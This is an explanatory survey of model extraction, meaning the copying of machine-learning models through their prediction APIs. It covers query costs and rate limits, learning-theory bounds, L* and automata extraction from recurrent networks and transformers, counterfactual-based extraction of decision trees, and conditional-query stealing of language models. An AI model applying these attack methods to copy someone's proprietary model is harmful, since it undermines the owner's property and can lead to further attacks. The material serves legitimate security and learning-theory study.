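# Query complexity of model extraction and its relation to active learning

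## What model extraction is and how its queries are counted

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without access to its parameters or training data. The usual setting is a paid prediction service. For example, a company trains a model to sort photographs into categories and charges customers for each photograph they submit. An attacker opens a customer account, submits photographs, records the label returned for each, and trains a second model on the pairs. The company's model is the target model, the attacker's copy is the substitute model, and each input sent to the target model is a query.

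An attacker with a good copy of a model can keep making predictions for free. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) also describes attackers who want to learn about the private data used to train a model, or to study a spam or fraud detector so they can evade it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also notes that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, which are stronger once the attacker knows the model's weights. All these attackers must query someone else's server, so researchers judge an attack largely by how many queries it needs.

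### Why the number of queries matters

Price is the most direct reason to count queries. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, while a competing service, BigML, charged between $0.10 and $5. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2020) recovered a linear classifier with 64 input features in 900 queries, which would cost nine cents at the Amazon rate they used of $0.0001 per query. Google Cloud still charges for image analysis per image and per type of analysis, with the first 1,000 units free each month. Prices like these don't protect small models, but they start to matter when an attack needs millions of queries. At the Amazon rate, ten million would cost $1,000.

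Services also limit how fast a customer may send queries. Google Cloud sets a quota of 1,800 label-detection requests a minute. At that rate, a million queries take a little over nine hours. Every query also leaves a record with the provider. NIST lists limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones among the available defences, but warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around both.

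The number of queries an attack uses differs from its computing time, and one can rise while the other falls. When Tramèr and colleagues extracted a small neural network, their solver took 155 seconds to fit a copy to 1,112 answers but only 89 seconds to fit a better one to 11,125. They also copied a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknown parameters. They estimated that sending the 41,216 queries one after another would take less than an hour, while the computation that followed took ten hours.

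The query count also excludes the work of gathering inputs. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues gave an attacker the 73,257 training images of a house-number recogniser, without their labels, and a budget of 250 queries. A substitute trained only on the 250 answers classified 79.25% of test images correctly, while one that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 95.82%. Both attacks used 250 queries, but the second also required a large collection of relevant images.

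### Where the question came from

Researchers were counting the queries needed to attack a classifier before commercial prediction services existed. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who sends test messages to an account behind a spam filter and watches which ones get through. The spammer needs only a message that passes and differs little from the intended one, rather than a full copy of the filter, and must find it with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. For filters whose features are the presence or absence of words, they proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. The spammer can still use polynomially many queries to find a message that needs at most twice as many changed words as the best possible message. In their experiments,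 excluding runs that failed at the first step, the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer tried.

Tramèr and colleagues shifted the goal from evading a model to duplicating it. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and then attacked them from outside. With 650 to 4,013 queries, they made copies that matched the originals on every input tested. These attacks relied on the confidence values the services returned with each label. Without them, attacks on some kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries.

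The 2020 paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared model extraction to active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Active learning exists because labels are often expensive. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the example of speech recordings, where a trained linguist needs nearly seven hours to annotate one minute of sound at the finest level. When the labels come from a server that charges for each one, using fewer labels means making fewer queries. However, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, still judged existing theoretical frameworks insufficient to quantify the limits of what an attacker can extract.

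### The extraction experiment

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define an experiment between an attacker and a server so that the number of queries needed to copy a model has a definite value. The experiment starts with a hypothesis class, which is a set of functions that includes the target, such as all linear classifiers on 64 features. It also fixes in advance a measure of the copy's error, a tolerance ε and a query budget q.

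1. The server holds one function f from the class. The attacker knows the class but does not know which member the server holds.
2. The attacker chooses an input x and sends it. The server returns f(x) and nothing else. The attacker may use all earlier answers when choosing the next input.
3. After at most q such rounds, the attacker outputs a function g.
4. The result of the experiment is 1 if the error of g is at most ε, and 0 otherwise.

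An attacker carries out an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ if, for every f in the class, the result is 1 with probability at least γ over the attacker's own random choices. For example, a 0.01-extraction attack of complexity 1,000 and confidence 0.95 sends at most 1,000 queries and, for every f in the class, ends with an error of at most 0.01 with probability at least 0.95. Requiring this for every f excludes a procedure that always outputs the same model and is occasionally right. The query complexity is the number of queries that suffices, or that any attacker needs, for a given ε and γ.

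Real services differ from this set-up in ways that can make extraction harder or easier. In 2016, Google did not reveal which training algorithm its service used, so attackers could not assume they knew the hypothesis class. But most of the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned confidence values, which give an attacker far more information than a label alone.

Linear regression is the easiest class to work through. The target computes

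f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d

from d input features, and its d + 1 parameters are the attacker's unknowns. Each query yields one linear equation in them. Suppose d = 2 and the attacker sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The answers are a₀, a₀ + a₁ and a₀ + a₂. If the server returns 3, 5 and 2, then a₀ = 3, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −1, and the copy is exact. In general the attacker needs d + 1 inputs that are independent, in the sense that no equation follows from the others. With only d queries, infinitely many settings of the parameters fit the answers equally well. In the terms of the definition, this is a 0-extraction attack of complexity d + 1 and confidence 1. The attacker can also choose all the inputs beforehand, since no query depends on an earlier answer.

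The same approach works on logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, if the server reports a probability. That probability is a fixed, invertible function of w·x + β, where w holds the weights and β is a constant. Inverting the function gives a linear equation in w and β, so d + 1 queries again recover all the parameters. On the two-class data sets of Tramèr and colleagues, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. If the server returns only "yes" or "no", each answer gives an inequality instead of an equation. The answers then narrow down the parameters without determining them exactly, so the number of queries depends on how much error the attacker will accept.

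### A count needs an error measure

The number of queries needed also depends on how error is measured. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small neural networks are extremely hard to copy exactly because they output zero everywhere except on a tiny part of the input space. If each feature takes p possible values, a network with 3k hidden units can confine its non-zero outputs to one part in pᵏ of the space, and finding that part takes on the order of pᵏ queries in the worst case. For 8-bit pixel values and k = 3, that is about 16.8 million queries. But if the copy may be wrong on one in a million inputs chosen uniformly at random, the attack takes no queries, because the function that always returns zero is accurate enough.

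Four measures recur in the literature. For linear classifiers, researchers often use the distance between weight vectors, which is the Euclidean distance between the target's and the substitute's weights after each vector is scaled to length 1. The nine-cent attack above stopped when this distance had fallen to 0.0001. If inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction, two classifiers this close disagree on roughly 3 inputs in 100,000, because the share of disagreement is the angle between the weight vectors divided by π. The share can be much larger if the inputs cluster near the boundary between the classes. This measure does not suit neural networks, because two networks that compute the same function can have quite different weights. For example, the common ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so one can double the weights entering it and halve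 those leaving it without changing any output.

A second measure, the error under uniform inputs, is the share of inputs on which the two models give different labels when the inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the whole input space. It requires no knowledge of the target's data, but most of those inputs are ones no customer would send, such as images that look like static.

Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of test inputs on which the substitute and the target give the same label, where the test inputs resemble the data that the target was built for. Accuracy is the share of those inputs on which the substitute gives the true label. The two come apart whenever the target makes mistakes. If a target is right on 90% of test inputs, a substitute that is right on all of them agrees with it on only 90%. A substitute that is also 90% accurate may agree with it anywhere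 from 80% to 100% of the time, depending on how far their mistakes overlap. A thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while someone planning to fool the target needs agreement, mistakes included. (What Tramèr and colleagues call extraction accuracy is agreement in this sense.)

An attack can look more or less successful depending on which inputs are used to compare the copy with its target. In the neural-network experiment of Tramèr and colleagues, the copy made from 1,112 queries agreed with its target on 98.17% of test inputs and 94.32% of uniformly random ones. Jagielski and colleagues found a much wider gap with small pictures of clothing. Their copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images but only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs, even though the attacker had the target's own training images. Query counts from two papers are comparable only if both use the same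 measure of agreement.

### What learning theory supplies

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard theory of how many labelled examples a learner needs. It grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and Leslie Valiant in 1984. The learner receives labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a function whose error on fresh examples from the same distribution is at most ε. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that makes this possible. The quantity 1 − δ corresponds to the confidence γ of an extraction attack. A PAC learner cannot choose its examples, so it corresponds to an attacker who sends randomly drawn inputs. It is therefore the baseline for any claim that choosing queries reduces the number needed.

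The sample complexity depends on how rich the hypothesis class is, which is usually measured by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, thresholds on a line label every point to the left of some cut −1 and every point to the right +1. A single point can receive either label, depending on where the cut falls. With two points, no cut gives +1 to the left one and −1 to the right one, so the VC dimension is 1. Linear classifiers in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin have VC dimension d.

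The number of examples needed depends on whether learning is realizable or agnostic. Learning is realizable if some function in the class matches the target exactly. In agnostic learning, no function has to match, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best function in the class. In the realizable case, the number of examples grows as (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is now the VC dimension. This exact rate was an open problem for decades, as *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) recounts, until Steve Hanneke settled it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). In the agnostic case, the number grows as (d + log(1/δ))/ε². With d = 64 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants and δ, the realizable rate gives 6,400 examples and the agnostic rate gives 640,000.

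An attacker who copies a linear classifier with another linear classifier is in the realizable case, but one who copies a network of unknown design may not be. Such an attacker still has an advantage over the general agnostic learner if the target always gives the same label to the same input. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this intermediate case in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. How much the consistency helps depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of points on which two of its functions differ. If the diameter is a finite number K, the number of examples grows only as 1/ε, multiplied by a factor that includes the cube root of K. If it is infinite, the 1/ε² growth remains. Linear classifiers on real-valued inputs have infinite diameter, so approximating a target outside the class can still take on the order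 of 1/ε² random examples, even when the target is consistent.

### Three ways of obtaining queries

An active learner improves on random examples by choosing what to ask, and Settles distinguishes three settings according to where the candidates come from.

- **Query synthesis.** The learner constructs any input it likes, such as an image made by blending a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.
- **Stream-based sampling.** Inputs arrive one at a time and the learner decides on the spot whether to pay for a label, as with readings from a sensor.
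- **Pool-based sampling.** The learner holds a fixed collection of unlabelled inputs and picks from it, as when an attacker with 1.3 million public photographs submits 130,000 of them.

Synthesis has worked poorly with human labellers. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a learner generated images of handwritten characters, many of which were unrecognisable hybrids. A prediction service avoids this problem because it returns a label for any input in the right format. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore consider synthesis the best fit for extraction, because it assumes nothing about the attacker's knowledge of the target's data. They observe that any learner that synthesises its queries can be used directly as an extraction attack. They exclude equivalence queries, in which the learner submits a complete copy to check whether it is exact, because none of the services they examined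 would answer one.

Jagielski and colleagues start from a different attacker, one who already has unlabelled data of the relevant kind and wants labels for it. This attacker would naturally choose queries from that pool and measure success by accuracy or agreement on similar data. An attacker who synthesizes queries and knows nothing about the data distribution has no such test set, so results on synthesis usually report the distance between weight vectors or the error under uniform inputs.

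## Exact learning with membership and equivalence queries

An attacker who can send any input may hope to recover the target exactly instead of approximating it. Exact learning is the branch of learning theory that studies when this is possible and how many queries it takes. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, describes a learner who puts questions to a teacher who knows the target. Most results concern two kinds of question:

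- **Membership query.** The learner names an input and the teacher gives its label. A call to a prediction service is a membership query.
- **Equivalence query.** The learner proposes a complete copy. If the copy is exact, the teacher confirms it. Otherwise the teacher returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the copy and the target differ.

For example, suppose the target is the rule that decides which of two poker hands wins. In a membership query, the learner asks the teacher whether the first of two particular hands wins. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could refute this with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks. The teacher can return any counterexample, so a learning method has to work for all of them.

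### The L* algorithm

The best-known method in this model is L*, which *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced for finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, updates its state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string based on the state it ends in.

A login system that locks an account permanently after two failed attempts in a row can be modeled as an automaton. The automaton reads s for a successful attempt and f for a failed one, and accepts a string if the account ends up locked. It accepts sff but rejects fsf. The smallest automaton for this rule has three states: no recent failure, one recent failure, and locked. The learner knows that the symbols are s and f, but not the rule or the number of states.

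The learner records answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a string, each column for an ending to add to it, and each entry is 1 if the target accepts the combined string. If two strings have different rows, they must lead to different states, because the same ending produces different results. The run goes as follows:

1. The learner starts with the empty string and its one-symbol extensions, s and f, and adds no ending. Three membership queries all return 0. The rows look the same, so the learner builds an automaton with one state, in which the account never locks.
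2. The learner submits this automaton as an equivalence query. The teacher rejects it and returns the counterexample ff.
3. The learner adds f and ff to the table, together with their one-symbol extensions. The empty string and f both have the entry 0, which suggests that they lead to the same state. But adding f to each gives f, which the target rejects, and ff, which it accepts. The learner separates them by adding a column for the ending f.
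4. The table now has three different rows, and every one-symbol extension matches one of them. The learner reads off a three-state automaton and submits it, and the teacher confirms that it is exact.

| String | Nothing added | f added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | no recent failure |
| f | 0 | 1 | one recent failure |
| ff | 1 | 1 | locked |
| s | 0 | 0 | no recent failure |
| fs | 0 | 0 | no recent failure |
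| ffs | 1 | 1 | locked |
| fff | 1 | 1 | locked |

The bottom four rows give the remaining transitions. For instance, fs has the same row as the empty string, so a success after one failure returns the system to its starting state. The run took two equivalence queries and ten membership queries. The label of ff came from the counterexample, so it needed no membership query.

In general, if the smallest automaton for the target has n states, the table never has more than n different rows. Every failed equivalence query leads to at least one new row, so the learner needs at most n equivalence queries, including the last one, which succeeds. If there are c symbols and no counterexample is longer than m, the table has at most (c + 1)(n + m(n − 1)) rows, including duplicates, and n columns. Each entry takes at most one membership query. With two symbols, 100 states and counterexamples of up to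 100 symbols, that is at most 3 million membership queries.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a version that uses fewer queries. For each counterexample, the learner adds one well-chosen suffix as a column instead of adding every prefix as a row. This limits the same table to 30,000 entries, though finding the suffixes takes additional queries.

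### Why membership queries alone can fail

A prediction service answers only membership queries, and some targets take exponentially many of these to learn. Suppose the target returns 1 on a single secret string of n bits and 0 on all others, like a password check. In Angluin's proof, the teacher has not yet chosen the secret and answers 0 to every query as long as at least two strings remain possible. Each query eliminates only one string, so any method needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. At the Amazon rate, learning a 20-bit secret would cost about $105 and a 40-bit secret about $110 million.

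A single equivalence query is guaranteed to reveal the secret password only if the learner may propose a function outside the class. The learner can then propose the function that rejects every string, and the only possible counterexample is the password. If every proposal must be a function that accepts exactly one string, the teacher can reject a wrong guess and return the guessed string as the counterexample, which eliminates only that string.

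The same method works for any finite class. The learner proposes the majority vote of the version space, the set of functions that fit all the answers so far. Each counterexample then rules out at least half of these functions, so log₂ N equivalence queries are enough for a class of N functions. However, computing the vote is impractical for most classes.

This also explains why L* needs counterexamples. An automaton with n + 2 states can accept one string of length n and nothing else, so Angluin concludes that learning automata of this size from membership queries alone takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. L* first proposes an automaton that rejects everything, and the teacher must return the accepted string as a counterexample. Angluin (1990) proves in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn finite automata from equivalence queries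 alone either.

Neural networks can hide a secret in the same way, which is the reason for the worst-case count of pᵏ queries that Jagielski and colleagues prove for networks with 3k hidden units. Suppose each feature takes p evenly spaced values, a distance w apart. Three ReLU units can detect whether a feature x has the value c:

b(x) = ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)

This expression equals w when x = c and 0 at every other permitted value. A network can compute it for k features, add the results, subtract (k − 1)w and apply a final ReLU. Its output is then positive only if all k features have their secret values. Every other query returns zero, so seeing the network's raw scores instead of its labels doesn't help. With 8-bit pixels, going from three secret features to four raises the number of queries from 16.8 million to 4.3 billion, which would cost about $430,000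 at the Amazon rate.

### Measuring how many queries a class needs

The VC dimension determines how many random examples a learner needs, but not how many membership queries. On a line of one million points, threshold functions have VC dimension 1, and binary search finds the threshold in 20 queries. Functions that return 1 on exactly one of the points also have VC dimension 1, but finding that point can take 999,999 queries.

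Researchers have therefore defined other measures for learning from queries, and *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys many of them. The simplest is the teaching dimension. A helpful teacher picks labelled examples that rule out every function in the class except the target, and the teaching dimension is the number of examples the teacher needs for the function that is hardest to teach. For thresholds it is 2, because the points on either side of the cut are enough.

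A learner who is certain of the target must have collected examples that rule out every other function in the class, so in the worst case it needs at least as many membership queries as the teaching dimension. It may need far more, as with the single-point functions, whose teaching dimension is 1 because a teacher can show the secret point. A learner without a teacher has to search for that point.

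The extended teaching dimension accounts for this search by covering every possible labelling of the inputs, including those that match no function in the class. For each labelling, there is a fewest number of inputs whose labels leave at most one function in the class possible, and the extended teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers. If every point on the line is labelled 0, narrowing the single-point functions down to one takes 999,999 points. For thresholds the dimension is still 2, because a labelling that matches no threshold must somewhere have a +1 immediately to the left of a −1, and those two points rule out every threshold.

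If E is the extended teaching dimension and the class contains N functions, the number of membership queries needed in the worst case lies between the larger of E and log₂ N, and the product E log₂ N. The lower bound has two parts:

- If the answers follow the hardest labelling, at least two functions remain possible until the learner has sent E queries.
- A yes-or-no answer can leave at least half of the functions possible, so log₂ N answers may be needed to single one out.

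For the upper bound, the learner takes the majority vote of the version space and queries the E inputs that would leave at most one function if every answer matched the vote. If any answer differs, at least half of the functions are ruled out. The learner therefore finishes within log₂ N rounds of at most E queries each. For the thresholds above, this gives between 20 and 40 queries.

Other combinations of queries have their own measures, which *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension* unifies. For equivalence queries alone, the measure is the strong consistency dimension. This is the smallest number d such that, whenever a set of labelled examples fits no function in the class, at most d of those examples are enough to show it.

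Certificate size is the measure for membership and equivalence queries together. It is the number of labelled inputs needed to prove that a function lies outside the class. Automata with at most n states have small certificates. If a target needs more states, some n + 1 strings lead to different states, and two labelled strings are enough to separate each pair. At most n(n + 1) labelled strings therefore prove that n states are too few. For single-point functions, by contrast, the function that rejects every input lies outside the class, and proving this requires the label of every input.

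Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues give a related condition that covers all six query types in Angluin's 1988 paper. They prove that a class is learnable with a polynomial number of queries if and only if every subset of it has a good query, meaning one that eliminates a substantial share of the subset whatever the answer is. Binary search always has a good query, but a password search does not, because the usual answer to a guess eliminates only one candidate.

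An attacker can rarely calculate these measures for a real service, because that requires knowing the hypothesis class. But the measures can still be used to show that membership queries have no useful general guarantee for neural networks, since any class that contains all the secret-value networks described above has an extended teaching dimension of at least pᵏ − 1.

### Replacing equivalence queries with random inputs

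Jagielski and colleagues prove that answering an equivalence query for neural networks, which means deciding whether two networks compute the same function, is NP-hard even with access to all their weights. The standard replacement, which Angluin analysed in 1988, is to query the target on random inputs drawn from some distribution and compare its labels with the copy's. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner stops and keeps the copy.

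The number of inputs per test follows from a short calculation. Suppose the copy is wrong on at least a share ε of the distribution. It passes a test of q independent inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is no more than e^(−εq). The learner may run many tests, and the chance of wrongly accepting a copy must stay below δ over all of them. One way to ensure this is to allow a failure probability of δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second, and δ/2ⁱ for the i-th, since these add up to δ. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2ⁱ gives the size of the i-th test:

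qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test takes 369 inputs and the tenth takes 993. Replacing the two equivalence queries in the login example would take up to 808 random inputs, compared with ten membership queries. A target with 100 states could require 100 tests and about 380,000 inputs in total. An attacker who knows in advance that there will be at most 100 tests can give each the same failure probability, δ/100. Each test then takes about 760 inputs, for a total of about 76,000.

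The resulting copy is guaranteed only to be probably approximately correct, rather than exact, and only for inputs from the distribution used in the tests. In the login example, suppose the attacker tests with ordinary login records, of which one in 1,000 contains two failures in a row. The one-state copy, in which accounts never lock, passes the first test of 369 records with a probability of about 69%. It is wrong on only 0.1% of ordinary records, well within the 1% tolerance, but it misses account locking, which is the system's only function.

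However, the weaker guarantee can be far easier to achieve. For the single-string functions, where exact learning can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, Angluin shows that the number of random examples needed for approximate learning grows only linearly with n. The learner will probably see the secret string unless it is rare in the distribution, in which case a wrong guess causes few errors.

### Extracting automata from neural networks

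To test how much a learner loses by relying on random inputs, Weiss and colleagues ran L* with a recurrent neural network as the teacher. Such a network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries an internal state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. To answer a membership query, they ran the string through the network and recorded whether the network accepted it.

"Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples" uses the network's internal states to answer equivalence queries. Its method groups similar states to form a second, rough automaton, then compares this with the automaton L* has proposed. When the two disagree about a string, the method checks the string on the network. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its groups and compares again. Every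 counterexample found this way is genuine, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either one matches the network.

The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automaton from networks trained on seven standard test languages in under two seconds each. They ran another 54 experiments on networks trained on small random automata, and in 36 of them they recovered exactly the language the network had been trained to recognise.

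They then compared this search with random testing on two networks trained to recognise balanced brackets mixed with letters. Each useful counterexample added one level of nesting to the automaton L* produced. Within 400 seconds, the search through internal states reached eight levels for both networks, and the extracted automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. Random testing, with up to 1,000 strings of each length, reached only two levels for one network and three for the other, with agreement of 87.12% and 94.19%. Random strings are rarely balanced, so they seldom reveal a copy's errors on deep nesting. An attacker outside a prediction service cannot see internal states, so they would have to use random testing or something similar.

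Some networks are too irregular to copy even with access to their internal states, and a bound of n equivalence queries is of little use if n, the number of states in the automaton, is enormous. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. A search using the network's internal states quickly found that it also wrongly accepted 25.net, while 400 seconds of random testing found no new counterexamples. L* then produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the extraction ran out of time.

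In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars for nested structures such as brackets, which no finite automaton can recognize to unlimited depth. An earlier method for these grammars searched the internal states of recurrent networks. Their method instead uses random tests of the size qᵢ given above, so it needs only accept-or-reject answers and also works on transformers.

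The earlier method also assumed that the target rejects every unbalanced string, and never queried one. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, a learner that made this assumption produced a two-state automaton. When da Silva and Yovine allowed queries on unbalanced strings, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states, because the transformer accepted some strings that it should have rejected. The grammars from the two learners still agreed on every balanced string in the sample. A copy can therefore match its target on every input the attacker tried and still miss most of the target's behavior on other inputs.

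These methods all copy models that accept or reject a string. For models that generate text, Liu and Moitra (2024) study conditional queries in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*. In a conditional query, the attacker chooses an opening and the model returns a random continuation of it.

### Answers that reveal more than a label

Some systems give more information than a plain label but less than an equivalence query would. A parser, for example, often reports where an invalid string went wrong, which reveals whether the string could be extended to a valid one. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, call a query that returns this information a prefix query and adapt L* to use it. They prove that their algorithm needs fewer queries than L*, except on languages in which every invalid string can be extended to a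 valid one.

In the password example, if the system reveals whether a string is the beginning of the password, the attacker can find the password one bit at a time, in n queries instead of 2ⁿ − 1. In the login example, prefix queries provide no extra information, because any account that is still open can be locked with two more failures.

Counterfactual explanations reveal even more. They tell a user how an input would have to change to get a different result, such as how much more income a rejected loan applicant would need. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use such explanations to copy decision trees exactly. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, and so divides the input space into boxes with one label each. The attack assumes that the service returns the nearest input with a different label within any region the attacker specifies.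 It starts with the whole input space as one box and repeats three steps:

1. The attacker sends the centre of a box and receives its label, together with the nearest input in the box that has a different label.
2. If there is such an input, the features in which it differs from the centre reveal thresholds of the tree. The attacker splits the box at those values and examines the parts in turn.
3. If there is no such input, the whole box has the same label, and the attacker records it.

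In Khouna and colleagues' example, the input space is the unit square. The attacker sends (0.5, 0.5) and receives (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. A query in the upper part then reveals a threshold at 0.7 on the first feature.

Each of these queries works like an equivalence query restricted to one box. The attacker in effect proposes that the label is constant throughout the box, and the service either confirms this or returns a counterexample. When no boxes are left, the copy is certain to be exact, without random testing.

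The number of queries depends on how the thresholds combine. If there are m features and feature i has sᵢ thresholds, the thresholds can divide the space into as many as (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) boxes. In the worst case, the attacker needs one query to confirm each box and one for each split, for a total of twice the number of boxes minus one. Two features with ten thresholds each can produce up to 121 boxes, which take 241 queries, and five such features can produce up to 161,051 boxes, which take 322,101 queries.

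Khouna and colleagues judge these figures by competitive analysis, which compares an algorithm that makes decisions as it goes with one that knows everything in advance. An attacker who already knew the tree and only had to prove it correct might need as few as 2n + 1 queries, where n is the total number of thresholds. That is 41 queries in the two-feature case and 101 in the five-feature case, so the worst-case ratios are about 6 and 3,200. They also prove that no method that repeatedly divides the input space into boxes can achieve a better ratio, whichever point it queries in each box.

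The attack did much better than this worst case on trees trained on real data, including census and credit records. It consistently needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which requires the service to return which leaf an input reaches. It also copied random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because large forests are so redundant that a single smaller tree can often reproduce them.

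These savings depend on the service always finding the nearest counterfactual when one exists, which is unusual. Khouna and colleagues did this by running an optimisation solver on the target model itself. A service that used a faster approximate method could miss a counterfactual that exists, so the attacker could no longer treat "none found" as proof that a box has only one label.

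## Membership queries extended to language models

A classifier always gives the same input the same label, but a language model usually continues the same opening, or prefix, differently each time. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) adapts the membership query to targets with random outputs, using the conditional query mentioned above, which returns a random continuation of a chosen prefix.

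A continuation that appears once could be common or rare, so the learner has to send the same prefix many times to estimate its probability. If a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability of 30%, estimating this to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 8,000 queries.

Because the answers are random, a learner also can't copy the model exactly, so the theory measures error by the total variation distance between the copy and the original. This is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probabilities the two models give each text. At a distance of 0.05, the two models' probabilities for any set of texts differ by at most five percentage points.

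Choosing the prefixes can make an intractable problem easy. Suppose a model writes 20 random bits and then a final bit. The final bit is 1 if a secret subset of the 20 positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise, but the model flips it 10% of the time. Finding the subset from complete texts is the noisy parity problem, which researchers widely believe to be computationally hard as the number of bits grows. With conditional queries, the learner can send a prefix with a 1 in one position and 0 in the other 19. The final bit will then usually be 1 if that position is in the subset and 0 if not. Taking the majority of 15 answers for each position finds the whole subset in 300 queries, with a failure probability below 0.1%.

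Kakade and colleagues use conditional queries to get around a computational barrier, and do not claim that the queries reduce the number of samples. Someone with unlimited computing time could find the subset from a modest number of ordinary texts by checking every possible subset against them.

### The rank of a distribution over texts

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^T possible texts of length T, far too many to estimate one by one. A learner therefore needs the target to have a simpler structure, and Kakade and colleagues use low rank. Each prefix length t has a matrix with one row for each prefix of t tokens and one column for each continuation of the remaining T − t tokens. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that prefix. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be computed as weighted sums, where weights may be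 negative. A distribution has rank at most S if every one of these matrices does.

For example, suppose a model writes four letters, each a or b. Before starting, it secretly picks one of two styles with equal probability. In the first style each letter is a with probability 3/4, and in the second with probability 1/4. The probabilities of the last two letters, given the first two, are:

| Prefix | then aa | then ab | then ba | then bb |
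|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1125 |
| ab | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| ba | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| bb | 0.1125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.5125 |

The rows for ab and ba are both the average of the rows for aa and bb, so the rank is 2.

This model is a small hidden Markov model. Such a model moves at random among S hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. (In the example, the states are the two styles, and the state never changes.) The prefix h affects the continuation f only through the state s that the model has reached, so

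Pr[f | h] = Σₛ Pr[s | h] · Pr[f | s].

Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same S rows, one for each state, so the rank is at most S. The weights are 0.9 for the first style and 0.1 for the second after aa, and equal after ab.

Kakade and colleagues first considered a learner who can choose a prefix and a continuation and receive the exact probability of that continuation given the prefix. They generalised L* to show that such a learner can approximate any low-rank distribution with polynomially many queries. Their result for a learner who receives only sampled continuations requires a further condition, called high fidelity. Some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, which makes the bound on the number of queries exponential. They left open whether an efficient algorithm could work without this condition.

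### The Liu–Moitra algorithm

Liu and Moitra found such an algorithm. It uses conditional queries to build a compact description of the target, then generates text from the description without any more queries:

1. The learner estimates the next-token probabilities after a prefix by sending it repeatedly. It stores the estimates and reuses them, so that all later calculations are consistent with a single distribution close to the target.
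2. For each length t, the learner samples many prefixes from the target and keeps at most S whose rows approximately span the others. It chooses them so that the weights in the sums stay small. Full rows are exponentially long, so it compares them on a sample of continuations.
3. To generate text, the learner expresses the current prefix as a weighted sum of the stored prefixes of the same length. The same weights, applied to the stored next-token probabilities, give the probabilities for the next token, and the learner draws one.
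4. The learner updates the weights to fit the longer prefix and returns to step 3.

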